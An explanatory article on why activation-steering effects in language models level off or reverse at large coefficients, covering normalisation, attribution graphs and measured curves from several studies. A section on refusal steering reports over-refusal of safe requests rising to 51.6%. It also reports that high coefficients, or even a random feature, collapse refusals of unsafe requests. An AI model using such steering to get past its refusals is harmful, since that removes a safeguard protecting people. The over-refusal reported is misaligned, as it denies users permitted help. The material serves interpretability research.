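# Why the effect of steering a language-model feature levels off or reverses at large coefficients

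## Feature steering and the straight line it is expected to give

Feature steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it or editing the prompt. A researcher picks a direction in the model's internal state that seems to represent a concept, such as flattery or the French language, and adds a multiple of that direction to the state as the model processes text. The multiplier is the steering coefficient, α. A positive α should make the concept more prominent in the output, and a negative α should make it less prominent.

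Doubling the coefficient is expected to double the effect, and at small coefficients it often does. At larger ones the effect levels off (saturation), and sometimes it falls while the text stays coherent (reversal). At still larger coefficients the text becomes repetitive or incoherent (breakdown), which can easily look like reversal if the score only counts how often the concept appears. There are several competing explanations for saturation and reversal, and most involve a specific part of the model. Judging them requires knowing how those parts work and what the curve would look like if none of them interfered.

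### The residual stream and the blocks that read it

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token from layer to layer. This vector is the residual stream, h. Each layer contains two blocks, an attention block and an MLP (a small feed-forward network), and each block reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back:

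h ← h + Attention(Norm(h)), then h ← h + MLP(Norm(h))

Blocks only add to the residual stream, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 20 stays in the stream at every later layer unless a later block adds its opposite.

Norm stands for LayerNorm or RMSNorm. RMSNorm divides h by the root-mean-square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant; LayerNorm subtracts the mean first. Both give the block a vector of roughly standard length, however long h was. Models that normalise before each block are called "pre-norm". They normalise again after the last layer, and a final matrix then turns the result into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

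Attention is the only place where information moves between tokens. An attention head multiplies the normalised residual stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. At position t, the head takes the dot product of the query with the key of every position up to t, scales these scores, and applies a softmax to turn them into weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head uses them to average the values, and a further matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. In *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) separate the path through the values from the path through the queries and keys. The path through the values is linear when the attention pattern is fixed. The scores are quadratic in the stream even before the softmax, because each one multiplies a query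 by a key and both are computed from the stream.

Single entries of h rarely mean anything by themselves, because a model handles far more concepts than h has entries. Researchers therefore look for features, directions in the residual stream that stand for one concept each. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

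h ≈ b + f₁(h)·w₁ + f₂(h)·w₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, wᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and fᵢ(h) is its activation, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token. People label a feature by reading the passages on which its activation is highest. Contrastive activation addition finds a direction without an SAE and with less computation. It takes the average activation on examples that show a behaviour and subtracts the average on examples that show the opposite. Much of the evidence on steering curves comes from directions found this way.

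### Adding a vector, clamping a feature

The steering equation is the same for both:

h ← h + αv

When v has length one, α is the length of the added vector. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) set v to an SAE decoder direction scaled to unit length and add αv at one layer and every token position, including those in the prompt. When several features are steered at once, α no longer gives the length of the added vector directly. They summed three unit directions in one model, and because the three were not quite perpendicular, the sum had length 1.91, so a nominal coefficient of 500 added a vector of length 955.

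Clamping is also often called steering, but it is a different operation. It fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value k, which amounts to h ← h + (k − f(h))·w. On a token where the feature is inactive, clamping to k is equivalent to adding k·w. On a token where the feature already has activation 8, clamping to 10 adds only 2. The amount added therefore varies from token to token and is smallest where the concept was already present. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* uses clamping, letting users set features to arbitrary values and see how the output changes.

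In Ameisen and colleagues' work, each feature writes to many layers. Adding the feature's direction at all of those layers would count its effect twice, because the change made at layer 2 has already altered layer 3. They instead compute the changed MLP outputs once, at the start, and hold them fixed across a range of layers, so the MLPs in that range cannot respond to the intervention. If later layers tend to cancel a steering vector, this design will hide some of the cancellation that a plain additive sweep would show.

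### Relative dose

A coefficient alone gives almost no indication of how strong the steering is. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) sweeps α from −2 to 2, while Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen go to 1000. Part of the gap is convention, since Raj's vectors do not have length one, but coefficients are hard to compare mainly because the length of h varies. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the average length of the residual stream at the layers they steered in three small open models, from Alibaba, Google and Meta, and scaled their sweeps to match. The relative dose, η = |α|·‖v‖ / ‖h‖, is the length of the added vector divided by the length of h.

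| Model | Mean length of h | Largest α in the single-feature sweep | Relative dose | Rotation of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1577 | 1000 | 0.63 | 32° |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 400 | 0.52 | 27° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 10 | 0.29 | 16° |

A coefficient of 10, the top of the range in Llama, would be a dose of 0.006 in Qwen.

The last column follows from elementary geometry. If v is perpendicular to h, which is nearly true of most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, adding it turns h through an angle of arctan η and stretches it by a factor of √(1 + η²). A dose of 0.1 turns the stream by 6°, a dose of 1 by 45°, a dose of 3 by 72°, and no dose reaches 90°. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, work out the general case. Let c be the cosine between h and a unit vector v before steering. The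 coefficient that brings this cosine to a target γ is

α = ‖h‖ · ( γ·√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c )

Starting from c = 0, a target of 0.5 takes a dose of 0.58, a target of 0.7 takes 0.98, and a target of 0.99 takes 7. They argue that the angle carries the concept. Simple classifiers they trained to detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity did about as well on vectors rescaled to length one as on the originals, but were close to chance when given only the length. For sentiment in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were 92.4% on the rescaled vectors, 92.5% on the originals and 53.4% on length alone. The section on normalisation discusses how much the shrinking returns in angle matter for the output.

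The doses in the table are probably too low. In Qwen, with α = −1000, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured a stretch of 1.57 and a cosine of 0.64 between the steered and unsteered stream, which is a rotation of 50° rather than 32°. They attribute this to shorter vectors, about 840 on average, at the positions where the model writes its answer. A length of 840 fits the geometry almost exactly, predicting a stretch of 1.55 and a cosine of 0.64. But their stretch is an average over prompt positions, so answer positions can't fully explain it. The first token is a more likely cause. Aparin and Gaintseva found that in Llama and Qwen models the first position can have a disproportionately long vector, which raises the mean for the whole prompt. The Llama figures also suggest that the doses are too low. Random vectors of length 17.9 stretched the stream by a factor of 1.74, which implies a typical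 length near 13 and a dose of about 0.8 at α = 10.

Which average one divides by therefore matters, and papers use different ones. Raj uses the mean length of the unsteered stream at the chosen layer. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) uses the mean over the negative examples only. Under both conventions, tokens with shorter vectors get larger doses. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this by scaling the added vector to each token's own length, with doses from 0 to 1. How much the choice matters depends on the model. Aparin and Gaintseva found that, at three-quarters depth, the length at the last prompt token varied by about 8% around its mean in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 53% in Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma, a single α therefore gives different doses on different prompts, and a curve averaged over prompts mixes them.

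The strength of a steering vector also depends on the layer where it is added. Ameisen and colleagues note that in many models the norm of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer, so the same vector is a much larger change relative to the stream in early layers than in late ones.

### Why the log-odds should rise in a straight line

Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), are 0 when p = 0.5 and have no upper limit, so they can keep rising in a straight line as the probability levels off near 1. Suppose a behaviour starts at log-odds of −4 and each unit of α adds 2. As α goes from 0 to 4, the probability goes from 1.8% to 11.9%, 50%, 88.1% and 98.2%. This is an S-curve that flattens at the top, even though the log-odds rise in a straight line. Levelling off near 100% therefore needs no special cause, and many published steering curves show probabilities or rates. A curve does need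 further explanation if it flattens well below 100%, or if its log-odds flatten too.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a short derivation of the straight line. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, on which the internal state is a sum of concept directions, h = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …, with the directions close to perpendicular. If concept i is represented linearly, a logistic classifier can read it off:

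log-odds of concept i = w·h + b

A good classifier has weights w that point along dᵢ. If we set w = dᵢ and ignore the small overlaps with other directions, the log-odds are approximately aβᵢ + b, where a = ‖dᵢ‖². Steering replaces h with h + m·dᵢ, where m corresponds to α. This raises βᵢ by m and the log-odds by a·m, regardless of the prompt or starting point. In their Bayesian interpretation, steering shifts the model's prior belief in a concept, examples in the prompt supply evidence for it, and the two effects add in log-odds.

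With a fixed linear read-out, the predicted line is straight whether or not the features are nearly perpendicular. For any fixed w, adding m·dᵢ to h changes w·h by exactly m·(w·dᵢ), whatever else is in the sum. Overlap with other features can change the line's slope or shift it up or down, but cannot curve it. The prediction also relies on an assumption that Bigelow and colleagues state openly, that the probability of the matching answer equals the model's belief in the concept. Any curvature must arise between the steered layer and the answer, where the model in fact applies many further blocks, each with a normalisation step, and then a softmax over the whole vocabulary.

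The softmax on that path does not bend the log-odds when the behaviour comes down to two possible answers. Raj, for example, scores a behaviour by the probability of one answer against its opposite, ignoring all other tokens. The log-odds are then the difference between two logits, because the softmax denominator cancels. That difference is a fixed linear function of the last normalised residual stream. If a steering vector travelled straight to the output, with no block responding to it and the normalisation divisor unchanged, the log-odds would again follow a straight line.

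Bigelow and colleagues tested their prediction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using contrastive directions. For each of five personas (psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism and two kinds of moral nihilism), they used 1,000 yes-or-no questions asking whether a statement was something the model would say. They varied m and the number of examples in the prompt, up to 128. The response to m had the predicted S-shape for m between −3 and 3 on the first three personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two kinds of moral nihilism. The full model, which includes the effect of prompt examples, predicted probabilities at held-out values of m with an average correlation of 0.98.

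This is good support for the line at moderate doses, but weaker than 0.98 suggests. The ranges were chosen to include only doses where the effect still moved in one direction, and according to a footnote, increasing m without limit takes the state outside the region where the derivation applies. The fit was also scored on probabilities. Near the ceiling, log-odds of 4 and 6 differ by less than two percentage points, so a bend in the line there would barely affect the score.

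### Attribution graphs and what they hold fixed

A second source of the straight-line expectation is the attribution graph, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in its present form. An attribution graph maps how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. Its features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the SAE but approximates the outputs of the MLP blocks instead of reconstructing an activation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. In one of their examples, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for the word "Digital" feed features for saying a D, which feed features for saying "DAG", which raise the logit of that token.

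The number on each arrow in the graph is the source feature's activation times a weight. The weight sums the effects of every route from source to target through the residual stream and the value side of attention heads. The total input to a feature is the sum of the numbers on its incoming arrows. If a source feature's activation rises by any amount, the input to its target rises by that amount times the weight.

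Ameisen and colleagues make the attribution graph linear by running the model once on the prompt, recording every attention pattern and normalisation divisor, and treating them as constants. Both would change in a real steering run, because adding a vector to the residual stream alters the queries and keys, and also the length that normalisation divides by. These changes are two of the main suspected causes of saturation and reversal, and an attribution graph includes neither. The frozen model is still nonlinear in one way, because a transcoder feature stays at zero until its input crosses a threshold. A strong enough push can therefore switch features on or off, including features that were inactive on the prompt, which the graph leaves out by default. Ameisen and colleagues compare the frozen model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and becomes less accurate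 further away, so for steering the graph gives the slope of the curve at α = 0.

They check their graphs by steering the original model rather than the frozen one. Typically they suppress a group of features, often by flipping its activation to the negative of its normal value, and see whether the downstream features and the output change as expected from the graph. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of deleting the first feature. But they keep the attention patterns fixed in these experiments too. As they point out, this nearly guarantees that the direct effects match the predictions, so the real test is whether the indirect effects do. The check is even weaker for the shape of a steering curve, because deleting a feature tests only one steering strength and a rank correlation doesn't measure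 curvature.

In a broader comparison, they applied the same perturbations to the frozen model and to the original, again with attention fixed in both. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8. The discrepancies compounded over further layers, and were much worse in the size of the response than in its direction. They suspect that the missing normalisation divisors are the cause, but did not repeat the comparison with the divisors restored. Their explanation fits the idea that normalisation changes the size of a steering vector's effect more than its direction.

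A linear approximation is most reliable for small interventions, but these are often too weak to change the output. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for saying "A" as the second letter in their "DAG" example. The usual strength of −1 had only a minor effect on the logit, and they needed −5 for a clear effect. When they switch on a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often set it well above its typical activation. They call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc" and suspect that each intervention captures only part of the mechanism it targets.

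## What measured steering curves look like

An attribution gives the slope of the steering curve at α = 0. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how far from zero that slope still predicts the effect. They measured the log-probability of the correct answer in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. One backward pass per prompt gives the gradient of this log-probability, which gives the predicted slope along any feature's decoder direction. They then added the direction to the residual stream at the last prompt token, subtracted it in a second run, and compared the actual change in log-probability with the predicted change.

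The predicted and measured effects matched almost exactly for steps of a quarter of a standard deviation (of the residual stream's normal variation along the direction), with median ratios of 1.000 to 1.001. But steps that small typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, too little to be useful for steering. At larger steps, the predicted sign was right for 753 of 756 feature-task pairs at 2 standard deviations, 739 at 5 and 712 at 10.

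Predictions of the effect's size failed sooner. Guo and colleagues also scaled the steps to each feature's largest observed activation. When the step equaled that activation, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for 4% to 24% of pairs, depending on the model. At five times that activation, the range was 65% to 74%. Steps of that size changed the model's top-ranked answer token in 30% to 68% of runs.

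These results are weaker evidence about saturation and reversal than they look, because the measured slope combines both sides of zero:

T = (F(+ε) − F(−ε)) / 2ε

Here F is the log-probability and ε is the length of the added vector. Any part of the curve that is symmetric around zero cancels out of T. Suppose F(ε) = ε − 0.1ε². Amplifying the feature raises F until ε = 5, and F falls back to its starting value by ε = 10, yet T is exactly 1 for every ε. A curve can therefore reverse on the positive side and still agree perfectly with the attribution. The intervention was also milder than ordinary steering, which usually changes every token position throughout a response.

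### How the outcome bends the curve

Some of the bending comes from the choice of outcome measure. Guo and colleagues used the log-probability, which, like the probability p, flattens as p approaches 1 even when the log-odds rise in a straight line. If the log-odds rise with slope a, the log-probability rises with slope a(1 − p), which is close to a when p is small but only 0.01a at p = 0.99.

Most steering studies score whole responses, which flattens the curve even earlier. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen count a response as philosophical if it contains any of eight nouns, such as "consciousness" or "reality", so the rate can get close to 100% while those nouns are still rare. Their unsteered samples ran to 256 tokens. If each token independently had a 1% chance of being one of the nouns, 92% of responses would count, and at 2%, 99.4% would.

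Averaging over prompts can produce a plateau well below 100%, even if the log-odds rise linearly with α on every prompt. Suppose the log-odds at α = 0 are 4 on half the prompts and −10 on the other half, and each unit of α adds 2 to both. The average rate is 49% at α = 0 and 51% at α = 3, because the first half stays near 100% and the second half stays near 0%. The average then rises to 75% at α = 5 and 99% at α = 7, as the rate on the second half climbs.

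Outcomes that measure distance to a target reverse once steering overshoots it. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) steered a Llama model towards a target type of text and compared how often each SAE feature was active in the steered model with how often it was active in the target text. As α grew, the distance between these two sets of frequencies traced a rough parabola with a minimum, both at the steered layer and at four later ones. A state moving in a straight line past its target would produce the same kind of curve, so the turning point is not evidence that anything in the model resisted the steering.

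### Steady rise, saturation and breakdown

The fullest set of curves comes from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, who steered three features of Qwen3-1.7B at the same five coefficients. For features 22082 and 2932, they measured the share of responses with a philosophical noun on three introspective questions and three practical tasks (a tomato soup recipe, how a car engine works, how to change a tyre), with 12 samples each. For feature 26221, they measured the share with an AI disclaimer, such as "as an AI", on eight questions about the model's own nature. "Flagged" is the share of responses that a standard detector classified as degenerate text.

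| Feature and outcome | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22082: philosophical nouns | 0% | 9.7% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 91.7% |
| 22082: flagged | 6.9% | 1.4% | 0% | 0% | 5.6% |
| 2932: philosophical nouns | 2.8% | 18.1% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| 2932: flagged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.2% | 88.9% |
| 26221: disclaimers | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| 26221: flagged | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

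The curve for feature 22082 rises steadily until a dip at the last coefficient. The dip is five responses out of 72, and the detector flagged four responses at that coefficient.

Feature 2932 shows breakdown rather than reversal. Its rate falls from 51.4% to 1.4%, but 88.9% of the responses at +1000 are word loops or strings of unrelated tokens. The flat stretch near 50% before the fall is probably the averaging effect rather than saturation. In the sweep of another feature on these six prompts, unsteered Qwen used philosophical nouns in 93% of its answers to the introspective questions and in none of its answers to the practical ones, so a baseline near 50% means that half the prompts are close to the ceiling and half are at the floor. If so, amplifying feature 22082 spread the vocabulary into recipes and repair instructions, whereas amplifying feature 2932 made the text incoherent before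 that could happen.

The best example of saturation is feature 3997 in Gemma-2-2B, which Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen labelled as AI disclaimers and comparisons with humans. On the introspective questions, the disclaimer rate was 97.2% (35 of 36 responses) at coefficients of 0, +100 and +200, so it could rise by only one more response. The underlying log-odds may have kept rising, but we can't tell from counts this small, because 35 out of 36 gives log-odds of 3.6 and one more disclaimer would make them infinite. Later sections discuss curves measured in log-odds or on single tokens, which avoid this problem.

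Counts also hide changes at the bottom of a curve. Steering with feature 38565 in Llama-3.1-8B, which represents encyclopedic talk about what AI can do, added that vocabulary to none of the practical answers at coefficients up to +5, and to 50% to 80% of them at +10, depending on the task. These results fit either a threshold or steadily rising log-odds, because zero hits in 30 responses is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%.

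### Broken text that passes the standard check

Feature 26221 is the most interesting of the three Qwen features because its curve falls on both sides of zero and the detector flags almost nothing on the positive side. Disclaimers became less frequent at +500, which would not be expected if the feature simply represented disclaimers. The model instead adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and said it was "deep in contemplation and introspection" when asked whether it was sentient. Introspective words rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per 100 words. On eight new prompts, the disclaimer rate again peaked at baseline, at 23%, and was 2% at +500. The detector flagged no responses at +500, so this looks like a coherent reversal.

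However, the detector misses text that recycles whole phrases, because it flags a response only if it is shorter than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains 21 identical characters in a row. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also measured lexical diversity, the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, relative to unsteered answers to the same prompts. They called a response intact if it repeated no five-word sequence and its diversity was above a fixed threshold.

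At +500, the diversity of feature 26221's responses was 0.46 of baseline, and only 12 of 96 were intact, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Most started in the new voice and then repeated themselves. The fall to 34.4% at this coefficient therefore reflects a real change of voice in a fluent minority of responses and repetition in the rest. At +1000, diversity was 0.16 of baseline and no response was intact, so the fall to 0% reflects breakdown, though the detector flagged just 2.1% of responses. In a joint sweep of three features (see the section on interference), the detector flagged nothing at a coefficient where diversity was 0.35 of baseline.

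Another common check measures how surprising the steered text is under the unsteered model. Here it would have ranked the outputs in the wrong order, because the contemplative text was 6.8 times as surprising as baseline text, while a string of comma-separated words produced by another feature was only 1.3 times as surprising. Repetition is easier to predict than a new voice, so a filter based on surprise tends to keep broken text and throw out real changes.

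The closer check also weakens the case for the steady rise. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen had blinded reviewers examine the ten combinations of feature and coefficient that shifted Qwen's vocabulary most without being flagged by the detector. The reviewers judged the text from all ten degenerate, including one that used feature 22082. Llama's feature 38565 is the safer example of a rise that occurs while text stays readable. At a coefficient of +10, Llama's practical answers were slightly more diverse than unsteered ones, and 83% were intact.

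### Refusal curves and judges' scores

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, report an inverted U for refusals. They trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, chose one refusal feature in each of the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions, and added its decoder direction at every token position except the first. As α grew, the share of harmful requests the models refused rose, peaked at α of about 0.3 to 0.5, and then fell to near zero. On XSTest, a benchmark for over-cautious refusals, steering in the peak range raised refusals of unsafe requests from 59.5% to 76.0% in the smaller model and from 68.5% to 95.0% in the larger one. It also raised the larger model's refusals of safe requests from 3.2% to 51.6%.

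The collapse in refusals at high α could be a reversal, in which the model coherently agrees to help, or a breakdown, in which it produces gibberish. Both would score zero, because He et al. counted a response as a refusal only if it contained at least one of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". They did not measure coherence along the curve. In their control experiment, steering the larger model with a random feature cut its refusals of unsafe XSTest requests from 68.5% to 2.3%, which favours breakdown. If a random feature can do this, the collapse needs no cause specific to the refusal feature, and He et al. also attribute it to general disruption of the model. Still, a random direction might make a model compliant without making it incoherent, so settling the question would require reading the responses.

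The relative dose at the peak is also unclear. The published equation adds α times the decoder direction. If that direction had length one, α = 0.5 would be a relative dose of about 0.0003 in Qwen3-1.7B, based on the stream length Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured two layers later. A dose that small would hardly change anything, so the added vector must have been much longer. The peak at α = 0.3 to 0.5 therefore can't be placed on the same scale as the other Qwen curves.

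Morise found a different pattern when using steering to control the type of question a model wrote about a given topic, such as one about causes, consequences or alternatives. The steering vectors combined many SAE features. A second language model classified each output as one of seven types and separately scored its fluency and format from 0 to 5. Across 200 topics, the share of outputs that matched the target type rose with α, while the fluency and format score fell at high α.

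The match with the target type did not fall, so this is at most breakdown. Even breakdown is uncertain, because the second score's rubric gives only 2 out of 5 to a readable output with several sub-questions or a long explanation. A falling score may therefore partly reflect wordiness.

The first score is also unlikely to fall because the judge was instructed to ignore fluency and grammar and to pick a type even if the text was unclear. Garbled text full of words about consequences can still count as a question about consequences, but it would score zero against a list of refusal phrases. Breakdown can therefore look like continued success or a reversal, depending on how a study scores the text.

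In Llama, the effect of steering may have saturated below the ceiling for questions about scope. These peaked at a match of about 60%, while four of the seven question types reached more than 90%. The question type alone does not explain the limit, because steering Gemma-2-9B at layer 31 brought scope questions to 92.5% with nearly perfect format scores. Morise suggests that some types are less natural for a model and need a larger push, which damages the text sooner. If so, the match peaked at 60% because the text began to fail, and the concept's effect may not have saturated at all.

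### Coherent changes of behaviour

Gemma and Llama stay coherent at coefficients that change their behaviour, so they are a fairer test of reversal than Qwen. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen regard Gemma's feature 3997 as their cleanest case of a direction whose effect changes with the coefficient. At a coefficient of −200, the disclaimer rate fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and every response adopted a collective "we" voice, which 5.6% had used at baseline. Diversity was 0.98 of baseline, and 88.9% of responses were intact.

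This change of voice is real and coherent, but it isn't a reversal of the steering curve. Suppressing a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, and the disclaimer rate never moves the wrong way between −200 and +200. It does fall to 55.6% at +400, but diversity there is 0.51 of baseline and no response is intact. The Gemma result is surprising because the feature's label gave no reason to expect what replaced the disclaimers.

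Llama's feature 38565 comes closest to a coherent reversal. Across all six prompts, the disclaimer rate was 0% at −10, 38.3% at baseline (23 of 60 responses) and 13.3% at +10 (8 of 60). The text at +10 was as diverse as the unsteered text, and none of it was flagged. But the feature represents talk about AI capabilities, and disclaimers are only a related behaviour. Between baseline and +10, talk about capabilities spread into the practical answers. On the introspective questions, the number of answers using the feature's own vocabulary went from 29 to 26 out of 30, too small a change to count as a reversal. In one example, the model went from saying that it had no personal interests to saying that it could "process vast amounts of information". Talk about capabilities seems to have displaced the disclaimers. The result shows that a related behaviour can rise and fall along a feature's direction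 while the text stays coherent, but not that the feature's own effect reverses.

To find out how common coherent switches are, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen swept the 50 Qwen features most closely tied to the model's introspective style, generating 12,000 responses. Under a rule fixed in advance, a feature was a candidate if its typical words became at least 30 percentage points rarer than at their peak while the text passed both the detector and a surprise filter. Of the 50 features, 38 were classed as steady or flat and 11 as breakdown. The one remaining candidate produced the comma-separated string of words mentioned above, so the screen found no new coherent switch.

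This is weak evidence that such switches are rare. At the positive coefficients where Qwen's style could change, diversity had already fallen to 0.16–0.46 of baseline, so there was almost no coherent text in which to find a switch. The rule would also have missed feature 26221, because its typical words became more common at +500, whereas the rule required them to become rarer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did not run the screen on Gemma or Llama, where coherent switches would be easier to find.

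## Normalisation caps the effect of a growing steering vector

The added vector αv can be arbitrarily long, but every later block normalises its copy of the residual stream to a standard length before using it. As αv grows, the part of this rescaled copy along v approaches a ceiling, and everything else in it shrinks. The architecture sets this ceiling regardless of what the feature represents. How much of a measured curve the ceiling explains depends mainly on how long αv is relative to the residual stream.

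### What the next block receives

In terms of the length of h, RMSNorm is

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ √d · h / ‖h‖

Here d is the number of entries in h, g is a vector of learned constants, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Since g is fixed, we can treat it as part of whichever matrix is applied next. A block's input then depends only on the direction of h.

Now add αv, where v has length one and is at right angles to h. By Pythagoras the new length is √(‖h‖² + α²), so the normalised state, leaving out the constant factors, has these two components:

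along v: α / √(‖h‖² + α²) = η / √(1 + η²)

along h: ‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + α²) = 1 / √(1 + η²)

| Relative dose η | Component along v | Component along h | Gain from a little more α, relative to the gain at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

If the divisor stayed at its unsteered value, the component along v would equal the dose, η. Because the divisor grows, the component is 10% below η at a dose of 0.48 and 50% below it at 1.73. Normalisation is therefore a good explanation for a curve that flattens at a dose of 3, but not for one that flattens at 0.2.

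Most published sweeps lie in between. At the largest single-feature coefficients Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used, the nominal doses of 0.29 to 0.63 imply a shortfall of only 4% to 15%. The more realistic doses of about 0.8 in Llama and 1.2 at Qwen's answer positions imply 22% and 36%. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* stops at a dose of exactly 1, where the shortfall is 29%. Shortfalls of these sizes bend the curve noticeably but don't produce a plateau.

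LayerNorm gives the same picture, except that subtracting the mean removes any part of v that is equal in every entry.

### The limit at very large coefficients

The formula describes a single normalisation step. A real model applies many further blocks after the steered layer, and each could in principle respond to a larger α with a larger output. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that this cannot go on indefinitely. They write the residual stream after the last layer as

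h + αv + R(α)

where h is the unsteered stream at the steered layer and R(α) is the sum of everything the later blocks add. Each of those blocks reads a normalised input, whose size is fixed however large α becomes. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values computed from such inputs, and an MLP is a continuous function of one, so there is a maximum size that neither can exceed. R(α) therefore stays below a constant that does not depend on α, while αv keeps growing. After the final normalisation only v is left, and their Proposition 4.1 gives the logits:

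logits → Norm(v)·Wᵀ as α → +∞

logits → Norm(−v)·Wᵀ as α → −∞

W is the matrix that turns the normalised stream into logits. The result holds only if v is non-zero at every token position and, in models with LayerNorm, is still non-zero after its mean is subtracted.

The limit does not depend on the prompt. If a researcher also adds the vector at each position the model generates, the model ends up drawing every token from one fixed distribution, regardless of what it has already written. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, it would repeat a single token forever. We should therefore expect repetitive text at very large coefficients. The proposition does not give the coefficient at which this begins. The state approaches the limit slowly, because the influence of h and R(α) shrinks only in proportion to 1/α. When αv is ten times as long as the rest of the stream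 and at right angles to it, the state is still about 6° away from v.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the prediction on eleven language models, using contrastive vectors for twelve concepts. At α = 200, the ten most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for the joy vector, and "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean" for the mathematics vector. This fits the limit, in which the most likely tokens are those whose rows in W align best with the normalised vector. The tokens matched the concept more closely when the vector was added at middle and late layers than at early ones.

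They also measured cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the steered model assigns to the actual next token, on a million tokens of ordinary web text. It rose roughly as α² near zero and went flat at large |α|. The flat stretch is good evidence for bounded logits, because the softmax alone would not produce it. The paper's main theorems, covered in the section on competition between output tokens, concern a simplified model whose logits are W(h + αv), with no normalisation and no later blocks. In that model, probability collects on the token whose logit rises fastest, the log-probability of most other tokens falls linearly with α, and cross-entropy ends up rising linearly.

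The limit is proved, and the observed plateau in cross-entropy is consistent with it. None of these experiments removed normalisation to test whether the plateau would disappear. The plateau also appears on text unrelated to the concept, at strengths where the model's output no longer depends on its input. It therefore shows the limit taking effect at those strengths, but not that normalisation causes the milder saturation at useful strengths.

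### How the same formula produces a peak

Normalisation can make the effect of steering level off as the coefficient grows, and it can also make the effect fall. The elementary derivation below shows how the fall can happen. It is not taken from any of the steering papers.

Suppose a behaviour comes down to a choice between two answers, so that the log-odds are a fixed linear readout w of the final normalised state. Let H be the length of h, and let A = w·h and B = w·v be the readout's products with the unsteered stream and with the steering vector. Leave out the response of later blocks for now. Up to a constant factor, the log-odds are

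f(α) = (A + αB) / √(H² + α²)

They start at A/H and tend to B. The slope is

f′(α) = (BH² − αA) / (H² + α²)^(3/2)

If A and B are both positive, the slope is positive until α = BH²/A and negative afterwards. The height of the peak is √((A/H)² + B²), which is always above both the starting value and the limit. With H = 100:

| A | B | At α = 0 | Peak | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0, at α ≈ 133 | 0.8 |
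| 60 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.63, at α ≈ 33 | 0.2 |
| −60 | 0.8 | −0.6 | none | 0.8 |

In the first row, the effect grows from 0.6 to 1.0 and then loses half of its gain. In the second row, v supports the answer only weakly. The curve is back at its starting value by α = 75 and keeps falling. A researcher who tried only α = 100 would conclude that the feature suppresses the behaviour.

The effect reverses because h was already raising the log-odds. Steering turns the state away from h and towards v, and the readout is highest at some direction between the two. Beyond that direction, turning further loses more of h's contribution than it gains from v. When A is negative, h lowers the log-odds, so they only rise as the state turns away from it.

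In relative dose, the peak is at η = B/(A/H), the ratio of the limit to the starting value, which is 1.33 in the first row and 0.33 in the second. The effect therefore reverses early, even with a short steering vector, when the feature's direct support is weak compared with the support the prompt already gives.

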